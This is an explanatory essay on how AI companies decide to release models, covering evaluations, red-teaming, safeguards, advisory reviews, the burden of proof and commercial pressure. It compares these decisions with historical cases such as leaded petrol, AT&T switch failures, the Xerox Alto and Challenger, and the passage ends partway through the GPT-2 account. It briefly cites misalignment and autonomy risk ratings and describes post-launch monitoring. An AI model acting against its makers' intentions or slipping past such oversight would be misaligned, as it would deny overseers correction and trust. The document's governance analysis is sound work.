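# How release decisions change when an AI research lab becomes a mass-market product company

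## What a release decision consists of

A release decision is a company's choice about whether, when and in what form to let outsiders use an AI model it has built. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to answer questions, write computer code and, lately, carry out long tasks on their own. Five American companies have made many of the best-known decisions: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Microsoft, its investor and partner; Google; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic began as research organisations, and Google and Meta ran AI laboratories that for years mainly produced papers. The people who test a model, review the results and approve its launch now work in businesses with customers and competitors.

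A company can release a model to a few partners, sell access to programmers, put it in a free app, or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It cannot take the weights back once they are published. In a staged release, the company releases the model in several steps and makes a decision before each one, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019.

### From training to the public

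Heron, an imaginary model, is near the end of its training. In pre-training, it learned to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. In post-training, engineers used examples, ratings and automatic rewards to shape how it answers. They save copies along the way, called snapshots, and eventually pick one close to what customers will get. Testers want that snapshot because further training can add abilities or weaken refusals, so results from an earlier one may not apply to the released model.

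OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy linking dangerous abilities to release decisions, describes two broad kinds of internal test. Automated tests have preset scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold, a predefined level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. "Deep dives" are slower and can include laboratory studies and work by human experts. Testers use a variant of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best tools they have, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a model after launch. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report.

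Outsiders also red-team the model. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model do harm or break its rules. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive snapshots of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o over several months, according to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire. Meanwhile, the company's own staff may start using Heron for real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release.

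The developer then adds safeguards. It can train Heron to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, watch accounts for abuse, or reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two forms. The public got Fable, with a less capable model answering queries on some risky topics, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. OpenAI staff describe such protections in a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.

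Both reports go to a launch review, in which named people examine the evidence before a model ships. OpenAI's reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group advises an executive, who makes the decision. It can recommend launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

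If the decision is yes, Heron usually reaches the public with a system card, a document in which the developer reports how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI typically publishes one when a release advances the frontier of ability or brings a new kind of risk, so a smaller update may arrive without one. After launch, classifiers and investigators look for misuse and unexpected behaviour. Some risks are handled almost entirely at this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, argues that monitoring after launch deals with influence operations better than testing before it. The release decision is therefore made before most of the evidence about such harms is available.

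### Five questions

Real launches depart from Heron's orderly path at different points. Five questions help to identify those points, and OpenAI's written policy of April 2025 contains one set of answers.

1. What triggers a review? OpenAI covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. Every frontier model meant for outside release counts. So does a big change in how people can use an old model, such as publishing its weights. A compressed or retrained version of a model that reviewers have already placed below the "High" threshold ordinarily needs no extra measures.

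2. Who produces the evidence? Mostly the developer's own staff. OpenAI promised independent evaluation of abilities where it thought a launch warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". In November 2026 it began a closer arrangement, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes: evaluators from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work on site, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

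3. How long do they have? The testing window is the time testers have with a model, or a near-final version of it, before release. OpenAI's policy lists tests and reports but sets no minimum number of days. A company can shrink the window by launching early or by handing the model over late.

4. Who decides? The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates. That person also accepts whatever risk remains.

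5. Who can overrule a refusal? The chief executive again, who may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or act without the group's participation. The board of directors may reverse the chief executive. In certain circumstances a joint board with Microsoft reviewed launches as well.

### Vetoes, advice and the burden of proof

An advisory review ends in a recommendation that executives may accept or reject. A veto stops a release, and the launching team and its executives cannot simply override it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group conducts an advisory review. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot hold up a launch by withholding its opinion. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms.

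The board holds a veto in the sense that a chief executive cannot override directors who say no, but the policy does not require their approval before a launch. The Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees these decisions, can see how the process works and may demand reports. If the directors learn of a problem late, or do nothing, the model ships. With the same information, they would have much more power if the launch team needed their signatures.

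Advice can still influence a release when executives are free to overrule it, because overruling it leaves a record. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, and under the *Frontier Governance Framework* the company documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might change that judgment. How much this record restrains executives probably depends on who is likely to read it.

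Even a reviewer with a full veto needs a rule about the burden of proof in doubtful cases. Suppose Heron scores just under its developer's threshold on automated biology questions. Of five outside experts, two think it could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, two think it could not, and one wants a laboratory study that would take three months. If the reviewer's rule is that a launch needs evidence of safety, she holds Heron until the study is done, because nobody has shown that it is safe. A reviewer at another company might agree with her on every fact but work under the rule that a refusal needs evidence of danger. He approves the launch this week, because nobody has shown that Heron is dangerous.

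Companies have sometimes placed the burden of proof on the case for launching. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. Doubt about Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update, led Anthropic to apply its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards "as a precautionary measure", though it still released the model.

A lab can need less evidence to release a model if it compares the model with one it has already released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk assessment by noting that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 contains a similar argument about the company's most capable model at the time. This approach is reasonable if the earlier judgement was right, but any error in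 that judgement carries over to every model whose assessment relies on it.

Outsiders can also read the same card and disagree with the company. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of the second biology threshold and tentatively accepted its "low" rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions. But he rejected the conclusion that the model had not triggered an autonomy threshold, citing METR's estimate that AI research inside Anthropic was running at about 1.9 times its normal speed. He also wanted to know what biology score would have crossed that second threshold. His complaint seems fair, because without such a number a reader cannot easily tell which side had to prove its case.

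A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would explicitly put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such arguments an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### What a mass market changes

A laboratory that holds back a paper loses some credit. A company that holds back a product also loses sales, so each week it spends resolving doubts costs it money. It can release sooner by accepting a lower-quality product. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", without waiting for more precise filters. It accepted that the safeguards would catch some of its customers' harmless requests. The safeguards triggered, on average, in fewer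 than 5% of sessions.

Labs also consider rivals' launches when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, then announce it and remain more protective than the rival. The rationale is that one more dangerous model adds little harm when a similar one is already available. This rule makes a competitor's conduct a formal part of a safety review. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's share-sale filing as saying that the company will not slow down by itself, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some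 releases and starting others with selected partners, but that neither had stopped.

Partners and business customers plan around models they do not yet have. A contract can make a launch date an obligation, and refusing to release the model then has consequences outside the company. One model may also be used in several products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only vetted users can access Mythos directly, but the model's abilities also power a security product available to all Claude Enterprise customers. Reviewers who consider only direct access would miss the access that product provides.

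A team with a live product updates it often, and a full review of every update would take up much of the year. OpenAI cited its faster pace of launches as a reason to rely on automated tests, with periodic deeper checks on whether those tests still work. Its later governance document provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when it updates a model. Under that document, the company also considers every six months whether to revise its risk report on a top model, but it doesn't have to revise the report if a more capable model is less than a month away, a condition that a company launching every few weeks could meet repeatedly.

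Ordinary use causes harms that the thresholds do not cover. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The harm from a chatbot that reinforces one user's delusions, or gives another the wrong dose of a medicine, falls below both thresholds. OpenAI also tests for lesser and product-specific risks, but the thresholds and the two formal reports to the Safety Advisory Group are for catastrophic ones.

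A clean test result is also less reassuring when more people use the model. If testers hold 100,000 conversations with Heron and never see a particular failure, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3 in 100,000 (for *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*). If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, that result is still compatible with nearly 3,000 failures daily. The actual number could be higher, because this calculation assumes that testers talk to the model the way the public does.

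The same arithmetic also supports releasing, because no laboratory can hold enough conversations to find every rare fault, and users will find many of them within days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence for mass release, because a limited group of insiders found the faults and OpenAI could pause their access without disrupting service to customers.

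Revenue also pays for safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. A grant-funded laboratory would struggle to pay for that. OpenAI also reported that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and a business that depends on its next model has more reason than most to resent the delays.

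### The evidence and its limits

Companies write their own system cards and choose the tests they report, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety. Some of what companies publish runs against their interest, and it deserves more trust than their reassurances. In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", and said that it held its biological judgement "with some uncertainty". A written policy is evidence of what a company intended to do, but readers can only tell whether the company followed it by looking at a particular launch.

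Employees who thought the reviews worked well had less reason to resign over them or talk about them afterwards, so former employees' accounts may overrepresent critics. Those who stay may own shares or fear for their jobs, which can discourage criticism. A former tester may also have seen only one team's part of a launch and never heard the executives' reasons. Former employees' accounts are most useful for things they witnessed and others can check, such as the date testing began, and are much less reliable about motives.

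Reporters often withhold their sources' names, with good reason when the sources could lose their jobs. Readers then cannot tell whether three sources saw the events themselves or only heard the same story, or whether one of them had lost the argument over the launch. A leaked document or the company's confirmation makes an account much easier to trust. Witnesses who testify under oath are named and can be punished for lying, but lawyers choose the questions, and the witnesses may be recalling events from years before.

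The largest gap in the public record is launches that were delayed or cancelled. When a reviewer persuades a team to wait two weeks, the delay leads to no system card or resignation, and usually no news story. Any count of refusals based on public sources will therefore be too low, and nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much.

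## Earlier industrial laboratories, 1921 to 1991

Most launch decisions inside AI companies stay private, but lawsuits, public inquiries and historians have documented some much older release decisions at other organisations. General Motors, the telephone company AT&T and Xerox all ran research laboratories whose inventions could become mass-market products. NASA, a public agency, turned an experimental spacecraft into a regular transport service. These organisations differed in who could stop a release and in what influenced that person's decision.

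### Leaded petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engine knock, a fault in how fuel burns that limits an engine's power. Charles Kettering ran GM's research and Thomas Midgley led the project. Their team had already found other additives that worked, but lead was cheap, at a penny per gallon of petrol treated. In 1923, Midgley estimated that GM could capture a fifth of the petrol market and make about $36 million a year (Kovarik, *Ethyl*, 2005).

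Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned Kettering and Midgley about leaded petrol, and Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked whether the fuel might be a "serious menace to public health", Midgley replied that GM had considered the problem very seriously, though it had no experimental data. GM needed nobody's permission to put the fuel on sale in February 1923, so the only people who could have stopped the launch were those who expected to profit from it. Irénée du Pont, whose chemical company part-owned GM, wanted his staff to treat the work "like a war order", because each day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

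Making the additive was far more dangerous than pumping it. Workers opened the reactor vessels between batches and handled half-molten lead with shovels and boots. By the autumn of 1924, seven had died at GM's and DuPont's plants. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had just joined the two companies in a venture called the Ethyl Corporation, started up its own plant at Bayway that autumn. DuPont engineers visited in September and found the precautions there "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential DuPont report. The plant kept running, and in late October five of its workers died within a week, after delusions and violent spasms. In total, Kovarik counts seven deaths at Bayway, ten at a DuPont plant and at least two in Dayton.

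Officials then acted quickly. New Jersey's Labor Commission shut the plant in early November, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel. The companies said the dead men had been careless. On the risk to motorists, Midgley argued that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled leaded petrol for over a year with no reported ill effects. This was weak evidence, because hardly anybody was looking for ill effects and small doses of lead do their damage slowly.

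GM could also point to a government study. The US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust from engines burning leaded petrol, under a contract that let GM control the results and when they were released. GM told the government it was time to release them, and on 31 October, while the Bayway deaths were in the newspapers, the Bureau reported that the danger of lead accumulating in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, pointed out that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up, although dust was the hazard that worried her. She also warned Surgeon General Hugh Cumming that GM's funding would always cast doubt on a reassuring result. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had refused to do a study for GM because he wanted more freedom than the company offered.

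The Public Health Service held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales that month. Kettering and his partners told the meeting that they had no substitute for lead. Frank Howard of Standard Oil said that the industry could not give up something that had come "like a gift from heaven" just because it might be hazardous. This put the burden of proof on those who opposed using it. The organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but dropped that part at the last minute and ended the conference after one day.

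Kovarik uses company memos to show that the claim about substitutes was false and that the men who made it knew it. Midgley had called alcohol "the fuel of the future", and Standard was selling a benzene blend that performed as well as leaded petrol. It is less clear whether a substitute would have been as cheap, because alcohol had to make up 10 to 20% of the fuel, while lead worked in traces.

Six medical experts had a few months to decide. They reviewed a study of a small number of garage and filling-station workers in Cincinnati and Dayton, which found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious outward signs of poisoning. To estimate what the public would breathe, they relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. That engine had run for only 1,000 hours, and lead could not keep building up there indefinitely. In January 1926 the committee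 reported "no good grounds" for a ban, and leaded petrol went back on the market. The experts said wider use or longer exposure might reveal harm they had missed, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

It lapsed for about 40 years. The industry funded its own research through Robert Kehoe, who was simultaneously a university professor, the director of a laboratory named after Kettering, and Ethyl's medical director. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* attributes much of the industry's influence to its being the main funder of research on lead and health. In 1965, Clair Patterson, a geochemist who kept finding lead contamination in his rock samples, published evidence that the northern atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Members of his university's board who worked for the oil industry tried to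 get him dismissed.

In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1986. Type Investigations (2000) reports that average blood lead has since fallen by more than 75%, and cites an official estimate that lead-related heart disease had been killing up to 5,000 Americans a year.

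For a little over a year, cities, states and a federal committee all had a say in whether leaded petrol could be sold. The decision then went back to the seller, Ethyl. The committee's permission had no expiry date. If Ethyl had needed a new approval every five years, someone would have had to do the studies the committee asked for.

### Telephone exchanges

Until 1984 AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. It owned Bell Laboratories, which designed the equipment, Western Electric, which manufactured it, and most of the local companies that used it. AT&T therefore decided when a new exchange was ready, and if the exchange failed, AT&T also had to repair it and deal with the customers who lost service.

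Shortly after the Second World War, Bell Laboratories began to study electronic exchanges, in which a computer would control the connection of calls. In November 1960 it opened an experimental one in Morris, Illinois. Haugk and Yokelson (1963) describe a trial in which 435 customers depended on this exchange day and night for 14½ months, with no backup. The trial showed that software in a changeable memory could run an exchange, which had previously needed fixed wiring.

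Engineers replaced almost everything else, including the gas tubes, the relays and both kinds of memory. The more than 23,000 tubes that connected calls lasted the year but could not carry the ordinary current that rings a telephone. The exchange had two control units in case one failed, but the relays that switched between them were so slow that the exchange could lose part of a number a customer was dialling. When the commercial version was ready, Bell Laboratories (1965) wrote that "on the level of hardware nothing is left from Morris."

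That version opened in Succasunna, New Jersey, on 30 May 1965, with 4,300 customers. Engineers had started testing the design at their Holmdel laboratory in April 1963 and at Succasunna five months later, about 20 months before the opening. They first ran a program that gave each circuit a task and checked its response, starting with the simplest parts and adding others as those passed. Then they debugged the software that handled calls, which could mean reading about 8,800 lines of printout for a single call. Shortly before the opening, they tested the whole exchange with the traffic of a busy hour. Even then, only 200 selected customers could try the new services, such as short codes for numbers they often dialled.

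In the autumn of 1959, a year before the Morris trial opened, Bell's engineers set a deadline of mid-1965 for the first commercial office, and they met it. But this gave them nearly six years, and no rival would have taken their customers if they had needed seven. AT&T expected a switch to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. Regulation made that standard easier to pay for, because regulators let the company earn a return on whatever it invested. In *Testimony of Eli M. Noam* (1991), Noam, an economist and former New York regulator, told Congress that some of the spare capacity in the old network may have been "goldplating", which the rules encouraged. He also said that trying to remove every risk of failure would delay new technology too much. The public had waited 20 years for the exchange at Succasunna, and AT&T expected to take until 2000 to convert the rest.

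In 1984 a legal settlement separated AT&T from its local telephone companies. AT&T now had to compete for long-distance customers, and the local companies could buy equipment from outside manufacturers. Noam testified that competition had brought new services and software faster, with shorter testing. Under the price caps that were replacing the old regulation, shareholders rather than customers paid for spare capacity, so managers had a reason to cut it. He also saw some pressure in the other direction, because a company now lost profit when an angry customer left.

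AT&T's long-distance network failed on 15 January 1990. The company had loaded new software onto all 114 of its main switches in mid-December, according to a trade report relayed in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). On the afternoon of the failure, a switch in New York found a fault in a piece of equipment and began a reset lasting four to six seconds. A misplaced instruction in the new code allowed other switches to overwrite their own data while processing an incoming message. Their error-correction software then shut them down to reset, and the trouble spread from switch to switch. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that, for much of the afternoon and night, about half of AT&T's long-distance calls did not go through.

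The AT&T failure is better evidence for staged release than for more careful testing. *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports that the update had passed several layers of tests, so hasty testing is not an obvious explanation. The resets spread because every switch ran the same software, and AT&T could have limited the damage by leaving some switches on the old version. It would have had to leave them that way for at least a month, because the new code ran that long before the fault brought anything down.

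A software change released without the usual testing caused the outages of 1991. DSC Communications, a Texas manufacturer, made computers that controlled how telephone switches routed calls. One customer asked for the change, and DSC sent it to five of the seven regional telephone companies. DSC would normally have tested it for four months, but Frank Perpiglia, a vice president, told a congressional subcommittee that the company had skipped this "because the change was small". The Washington Post reported his testimony, and Zubairi reprints it for students in *To Test or Not to Test the Software*. When the computers ran into minor trouble, they sent out so many false messages that the ones needed to route calls were crowded out.

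On 26 June five million customers in and around Washington, Maryland, Virginia and West Virginia lost service for eight hours, and three million in the Los Angeles area lost it for three hours. Pittsburgh lost service on 1 July and again the next day. San Francisco's outage lasted only four minutes. *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (Deseret News, 1991) covered the later technical report, which traced the failures to a programmer who had typed a 6 instead of a D. Perpiglia had spoken of three wrong binary digits. This was probably the same error, because in hexadecimal D stands for 1101 and 6 for 0110, which differ in three digits. But the accounts disagree about dates. Perpiglia said that DSC distributed the change between December and April, while the later report described a patch for a problem that DSC had found during a field test in June.

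In either version, DSC itself decided that a change was too small to test, and its customers' networks failed when it was wrong. At the old AT&T, a designer who wanted to skip four months of testing would have been risking his own employer's network. AI companies make a judgement like DSC's when they decide which updates need a full review.

The outages of 1990 and 1991 do not prove that competition made telephones less reliable. GAO (1993), the auditing office of Congress, noted a widespread sense that disruptions were increasing, but found that nobody knew whether they were, including the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry. Some failures had nothing to do with new software. In September 1991, a power failure cut off most of New York's long-distance service, and AT&T admitted that its staff had not followed existing procedures (Los Angeles Times, *AT&T Tells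 FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*). The commission, which had been trying to judge the effects of competition without a count of outages, responded to the failures by proposing that telephone companies report every one.

### The Xerox Alto

At Xerox, the product side refused to sell what the laboratory had made. The company set up its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) after its chairman, Peter McColough, announced in late 1969 that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information". IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* repeats a legend that he then told his head of research to start a laboratory to find out what he had meant.

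PARC's answer was the Alto, a personal computer that its researchers had running in 1973. IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We're Still Living in the Xerox Alto's World* describes a networked machine with a mouse, overlapping windows, a word processor and email. Xerox staff used it for years. In December 1977, the company's internal *Whole ALTO World Newsletter* announced a new line linking PARC's network with the Xerox site in Webster. Xerox therefore had plenty of evidence that the machine worked in ordinary offices, at least its own.

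The laboratory could not put a computer on sale by itself. Another Xerox group in California designed a commercial version, the Alto III, which the company's office products division in Dallas was supposed to manufacture. Robert Potter ran that division, which made typewriters, and he wanted it to build its own new word processor, the Xerox 850. The two sides fought over what each design would cost. *Design Lessons from the Alto III* concludes that the Alto III had the stronger financial and engineering case, and that Xerox chose the 850 anyway. The Alto III never went into production.

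Potter's division controlled manufacturing, which gave him great influence over the Alto's launch, and he had a competing product to protect. He did not need to argue that the Alto was dangerous or even bad. An engineer at PARC who thought the company was making a mistake could improve the machine but had no way to make the company manufacture it.

Potter may deserve less blame than he usually gets for Xerox losing its chance at the personal computer industry, because that market did not yet exist. In 1981 Xerox began selling the Star, a descendant of the Alto, at more than $16,000 for a workstation, and few people bought it. An Alto III in the late 1970s might have failed for the same reason. But Xerox would have learned from a modest launch what customers wanted and would pay, which it could not learn from its own employees, who got their Altos free.

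### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint, sealed by two rubber O-rings, in one of its two booster rockets. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the decision to launch almost hour by hour, using testimony from the people who made it and those who opposed it.

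NASA declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights. It promised customers cheap, regular satellite launches, which committed it to a timetable while engineers were still learning how the vehicle behaved. The Shuttle flew nine times in 1985, when NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990.

Shuttle contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and the certificates went up through three levels of NASA management to a formal meeting about two weeks before the flight. A team met again the day before launch to deal with anything new. Since 1982 NASA had classed the booster joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after a flight came back with a damaged secondary O-ring, NASA added a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall center in Alabama, was responsible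 for imposing the constraint and could also waive it, which he did for six flights in a row. The officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the readiness papers for *Challenger* contained nothing about the O-rings.

On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings and make them seal the joint too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The coldest launch so far, with the O-rings at 53°F, had let more soot past the first ring than any other, but soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which weakened his argument. When NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to put a number on the risk, he said he couldn't.

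Thiokol presented its case by telephone that evening. Robert Lund, its vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, and Joseph Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, backed him. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which at that moment effectively gave Thiokol a veto. Mulloy protested that the company was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that under it the Shuttle might not fly until April.

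Thiokol's people asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

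Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Marshall usually made him show that the booster was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his team could not. Boisjoly noticed the reversal at the time, but Lund did not until days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, observed that the engineers could never have met such a demand, since most of the seals did hold.

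NASA's senior officials could not step in because Reinartz decided not to tell them. Around half past eleven that night, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the whole Shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the spent boosters, but did not mention the argument that had ended a few minutes earlier. He told the commission that no launch rule had been broken and that the people at his level had resolved the issue. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. His testimony is believable, even allowing for hindsight, because NASA had called off the previous day's launch over high winds.

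The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". The managers involved disagreed. Mason said that NASA's reaction had made little difference to him. Hardy described the discussion as typical of many before earlier flights, and Reinartz called it thorough and professional in testimony the commission published. They had obvious reasons to defend themselves, but a sociologist who spent years on the records came to a view similar to Hardy's.

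In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that the fatal 1986 decision grew out of what she called the normalisation of deviance, not a sudden lapse by managers who knew they were breaking the rules. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided that the joint had enough margin, and flew again. When the Shuttle returned safely, they accepted that amount of damage and judged the next, slightly worse case against it. By 1986 people inside the programme saw a damaged O-ring as a familiar condition with a standard explanation. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* sets out Vaughan's conclusions for people who work in aviation safety.

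Much of the testimony supports her. Aldrich found that the booster project had stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports about it reached him and nobody had to hide anything. Readiness reviews after early 1985 noted only that erosion had occurred again and was not of concern.

Vaughan's account explains the last evening less well. Boisjoly and Thompson had worked on the joint for a long time and had not come to see launching in the cold as normal. Lund and Boisjoly both thought it strange to have to prove that the booster was unsafe, so the meeting broke with custom on the most important point. A cultural explanation can also understate individual responsibility, since one man chose not to call Aldrich and four men outvoted their engineers. It also relies on hindsight, because NASA must have accepted many other small departures from design that never hurt anyone,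 and we single this one out as deviance because of the explosion. Vaughan's idea is probably most useful for explaining why the engineers had so little evidence to show by 27 January. Two years of tolerated damage had made the joint look safer than it was, and Boisjoly had been trying since October to get the data on cold rubber that NASA's managers asked him for that night.

### What carries over to AI

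People remember these four cases because the decisions turned out badly. Companies and agencies must have made many launches under similar pressure that went well and led to no inquiry, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often pressure leads to a bad release. They do show how it happens, and some of that should apply to software that learns.

Midgley and Mulloy both treated an uneventful record, one at filling stations and the other on Shuttle flights, as evidence that a known hazard was tolerable. AI companies do something similar when they judge a new model by one they have already released. They have far more experience to draw on, since a popular chatbot holds more conversations in a minute than the Shuttle ever made flights. But a good record is weaker evidence about a model that its makers keep retraining. Tetraethyl lead had the same chemistry in 1926 as in 1923, and a booster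 joint changed only when someone redesigned it. The release of a physical product is also harder to reverse. Nobody could take the lead back out of the air, whereas a company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers, though weights it has published are harder to recall.

The comparison with Bell Laboratories has two weaknesses as an argument for longer testing. AT&T could take the time because it had a monopoly, which left the public with high costs and slow progress. Bell's engineers also knew what a correct result was, because they could check whether the right two telephones were connected. Nobody can write down the correct reply to most of what people ask a chatbot, so doubling the length of a test may find fewer of the faults that matter than it would have at Bell. The telephone failures of 1990 and 1991 were also obvious within minutes, whereas some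 of the harm from a chatbot could be more like lead poisoning, with a small effect on each of many people and no clear point at which to stop.

NASA, a public agency, bought its boosters from Thiokol, a private company. That arrangement created the pressure on Thiokol, but it also meant that two organisations had to agree before a launch, and that a president could order an inquiry that put the managers' words on the public record. An AI company usually both builds the model and approves it for release. Its engineers face no pressure from an outside customer on the night before a launch, but they also lack a customer who has promised not to proceed over their objections. A staged release may have no single launch date, so an engineer with doubts may struggle to tell which meeting will decide whether it goes ahead.

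The Alto is the weakest comparison, since it posed only a commercial threat, to typewriter makers. But the case weakens the assumption that a person with the power to block a release will use it for safety. Potter used his influence to protect his own division's product. An AI executive could hold back a model because it costs too much to run, or because it would take customers from one already on sale, and tell the public that the delay was a precaution.

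## AI laboratories before mass-market products, 2019 to 2022

At the start of 2019 OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, so it lost no customers by withholding a model. Google and Meta had billions of users, but not for the chatbots their researchers were building. After a lab gains customers, its caution about releasing models has a fair chance of lasting if a written rule requires it, but may not last if it depended on one cautious person or on the lab having no product.

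### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could write about a page of plausible prose, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published only the smallest, with 124 million. It warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam.

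OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first. It promised to discuss the subject again in six months, but named no test that the larger models had to pass before release. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published, but the staff still decided what to hold back.

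OpenAI later described the whole nine months as a staged release. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that this was a revised stance, adopted in May. In its February announcement, OpenAI had said only that it was not releasing the trained model, which supports that account.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
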